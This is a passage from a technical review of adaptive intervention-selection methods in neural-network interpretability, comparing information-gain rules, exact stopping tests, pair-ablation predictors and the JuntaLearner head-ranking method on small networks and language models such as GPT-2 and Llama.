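The tests with continuous hues didn't include an information-based rule for choosing interventions, but the simpler version of the task did. In that version, each digit is pure red or pure green, and each unit is either on or off. The recordings cover a unit's responses only to small green digits and large red ones. Four explanations fit these recordings: the unit may respond to shape, to colour, only to both together, or to either. With three digits, there are 4³ = 64 hypotheses, or six bits of uncertainty. Each swap or recolouring counts as one change.

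The information rule chooses the intervention with the highest value of

−Σ pₐ log₂ pₐ / cost

where pₐ is the fraction of the remaining hypotheses that predict answer a. When answers are exact and the hypotheses are equally likely, the numerator is the EIG. An intervention that splits the hypotheses evenly at a cost of 2 scores 0.5. One that splits them seven to one at a cost of 1 scores 0.54, so the rule prefers it.

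The table shows average total costs for image edits. The last column is for a harder task, which has two pointers, four digits to select from, and 4,096 hypotheses.

| How the experimenter chooses | Continuous hue, radius 0.5 | Red or green, radius 2 | Two pointers, radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest separating intervention | 4.0 | 8.6 | 22 |
| Most information per unit of cost | not tested | 8.6 | not reported |
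| Random separating intervention | 5.3 | 11.3 | 35 |
| Random intervention of any kind | 33.9 | 25.9 | 518 |

The information rule did no better than choosing the lowest-cost separating intervention, though both did better than choosing separating interventions at random. Comparing the two rules is a weak test because they must often have picked the same intervention. The lowest-cost rule breaks ties by choosing the most even split, and ties are common when the only possible costs are 1 and 2.

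Adapting to the results also helped. A fixed set of interventions, chosen in advance to separate all the hypotheses, cost 15.1. For example, the experimenter may need to change the pointer first to see how the network treats the left digit. If the pointer's unit responds to colour, recolouring the pointer is enough, but if it responds to shape, the experimenter has to swap the digit. With an adaptive method, the experimenter can use earlier results to choose the right change, while a fixed plan must allow for both.

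Khanzadeh and colleagues also calculated a cost of 7.0 for someone who already knows the true hypothesis and only has to rule out the others. No method that issues correct certificates can have a lower cost. A trained policy that planned several steps ahead could therefore save at most 19% over the simple rules, before counting the training itself.

### Can a sample of hypotheses justify stopping?

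Khanzadeh and colleagues argue that amortized design methods can't replace their stopping test. When answers are exact and the list is finite, an intervention's EIG is zero exactly when all the remaining hypotheses predict the same result for it. So if the highest EIG within the radius is zero, ISS would stop too. But this works only if the calculation includes every remaining hypothesis. A posterior network or a sample gives an approximation, so an EIG of zero might only mean that the approximation left out the hypotheses that predict a different result.

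For example, suppose one in 10,000 remaining hypotheses disagrees with the rest about some intervention. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of including no such hypothesis. The intervention's exact EIG is 0.0015 bits, far too small for a neural critic with a typical error of a third of a bit to detect. The continuous test avoided sampling by using mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimization method, to find the highest and lowest output that any remaining hypothesis allowed. Each run required solving an average of 223 of these optimization problems.

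The argument is correct, but a sample can still support a weaker claim. If 1,000 independent draws from the posterior agree about an intervention, then with 95% confidence, the hypotheses that disagree have a total probability of less than 0.3%. Covering all 757 image edits within a radius of 1 raises this limit only to about 1%, which would be good enough for many purposes. However, the draws must come from the actual posterior, and an amortized posterior may be wrong in ways that more draws won't reveal. The draws must also be fresh, because, as Khanzadeh and colleagues point out, the members of a sample that survive after an experimenter uses it to choose interventions are no longer a fair sample of the remaining hypotheses.

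The exact test didn't prevent the failures on the bypass networks either. It correctly showed that all the remaining hypotheses agreed, but they were all wrong. Nobody can write down a complete list of possible mechanisms for a large language model, so leaving out the true one seems a greater danger there than sampling error.

Amortization can also be combined with exact stopping. A trained policy could propose the interventions and an exact test could decide when to stop, because a certificate is valid however the experimenter chooses among the separating interventions.

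### More experiments, but no better choice of them

In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) compared a heuristic for choosing interventions with random choice. The network was built by hand from 24 components with known roles. These included three critical components, three redundant pairs (either member could do the pair's job) and three complementary pairs (they contributed only when both members were active). A separate statistical model, made of decision trees, learns from the experiments to predict the effect of removing two components at once. The network itself doesn't learn from them, so the title is a little misleading.

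The decision trees were always given the results of removing each component alone, plus the results of removing 4 to 56 of the 276 possible pairs. Tomaszewski then measured the prediction error on pairs that had not been removed before. Across 30 versions of the network, increasing the number of randomly chosen pairs from 4 to 56 reduced the average error from 0.0335 to 0.0148 and raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.63 to 0.88.

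The heuristic ranked pairs mainly by how similar their connections were, how closely their activations were correlated, and how large their separate effects were. It did no better than random choice, and often did worse when there were few pairs. Tomaszewski suggests that the heuristic gave the model an unrepresentative set of pairs to learn from. This is the selection bias discussed earlier, and nobody used weights to correct for it here.

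The heuristic didn't calculate information gain, and it fixed the order of the experiments in advance without using their outcomes, so this result isn't evidence against choosing experiments by their information gain. The test also measured average error over mostly ordinary pairs, so a method could be good at finding the few unusual pairs and still score badly.

The decision trees did worse than addition. In a related experiment with 20 other versions of the network, adding the two components' separate effects gave an average error of 0.004, compared with 0.027 for a model trained on 56 pairs. By design, only 6 of the 276 pairs were redundant or complementary, so addition was nearly always about right. On held-out cases chosen because components interacted, the error from addition rose to 0.054, while the trained model's was 0.028. Surprisingly, a model trained without any pairs did better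 still, at 0.021. Starting from addition and using the experiments to look for exceptions might be more efficient, though Tomaszewski didn't test that.

### Searching for sets of heads in language models

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) chose interventions adaptively in real language models as large as Llama-3.1-8B. Their method, JuntaLearner, looks for sets of attention heads whose removal does the most damage. It doesn't use a list of hypotheses or calculate information gain.

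Each head has an adjustable score that determines how likely the method is to select it. At each step, the method draws several sets of heads and patches each set with activations from a different prompt. It then measures how much the logit difference falls and uses the gradient to raise the scores of heads in damaging sets. The sets get smaller over time, with default sizes of 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 for GPT-2 small. Large sets can include both a head and its backup, and small ones help separate their contributions. The method outputs a ranking of the heads.

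The method can also hold later heads at their original values, so they can't compensate for the ones it patches. In GPT-2 small, patching alone gives the main Name Movers an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74, which would suggest that the backups matter more. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged over different sets of heads held fixed, the effects were 1.16 and 0.60. In the full search, however, they estimated that holding every eligible later head fixed made the rankings worse on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3-1.7B, the third model, it produced circuits that were more specific to their task but worse by the other two measures. Patching large sets may already reveal many of the same interactions.

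The evaluation of the rankings covered five tasks per model and used three scores. The first measures how much of the behaviour disappears after patching the top-ranked heads, and the second measures how much remains after patching all the others. The third subtracts the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. All three give extra weight to small circuits.

| Ranking method | Damage when patched | Behaviour retained | Damage specific to the task |
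|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

Random rankings were far worse. But with one setting per model, JuntaLearner was hardly better than patching each head separately. The row with the best settings makes the method look better than it is, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose those settings from dozens of configurations after seeing their scores.

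The clearest test of whether sets help is to compare shrinking sets with single heads, keeping other settings the same. Vaidyanathan and colleagues estimated this difference with a Gaussian process fitted to their training runs. Shrinking sets did better on all three scores for all three models, but every estimated difference was less than one standard deviation from zero. The consistency is encouraging, but the nine comparisons aren't independent, and none is convincing on its own.

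The saving in time is clearer. Patching each head separately takes one forward pass per head per pair of prompts, or about 154,000 passes for Llama's 1,024 heads and 150 pairs. The number of passes JuntaLearner uses doesn't depend on the number of heads. On the slowest Llama task it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 for separate patching, but on the two smaller models it was two to eight times slower than separate patching. So adaptive choice can save computation on a model with many components, at least when the goal is to rank them. Removing a high-ranking set may not distinguish between competing explanations, since they may all predict that it will be damaging.

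### From small networks to large language models

The failure on the bypass networks probably generalizes to large language models better than the successes do. The method failed because it never tested a shared assumption that was false, which can happen in a network of any size. It failed even though the experimenters knew what each unit was supposed to do. In a language model, shared false assumptions are likely to be more common and harder to notice.

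The correct certificates depended on those favourable conditions. Each digit had its own unit, while a language model may spread a single concept over many activations. An experimenter would first have to find the right combination of activations, and choosing the wrong one could leave the truth off the list. Khanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the time their exact test takes grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. Limiting the size of interventions helps, but can still leave a large number to consider. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are about 498,000 ways to remove up to three of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, there are about 179 million ways.

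The measured efficiency gains don't carry over directly either, because they depend on how many permitted interventions are uninformative. ISS was three times as efficient as random choice on the red-and-green task, but about 24 times as efficient on the task with two pointers, where more of the digits were hidden. Most heads in a language model have little to do with any one task, so the advantage there could be larger still, provided the list of hypotheses includes the correct one. Likewise, adding separate effects worked well in Tomaszewski's network because it was built with few interacting pairs, so that result isn't evidence of how often heads interact in GPT-2.
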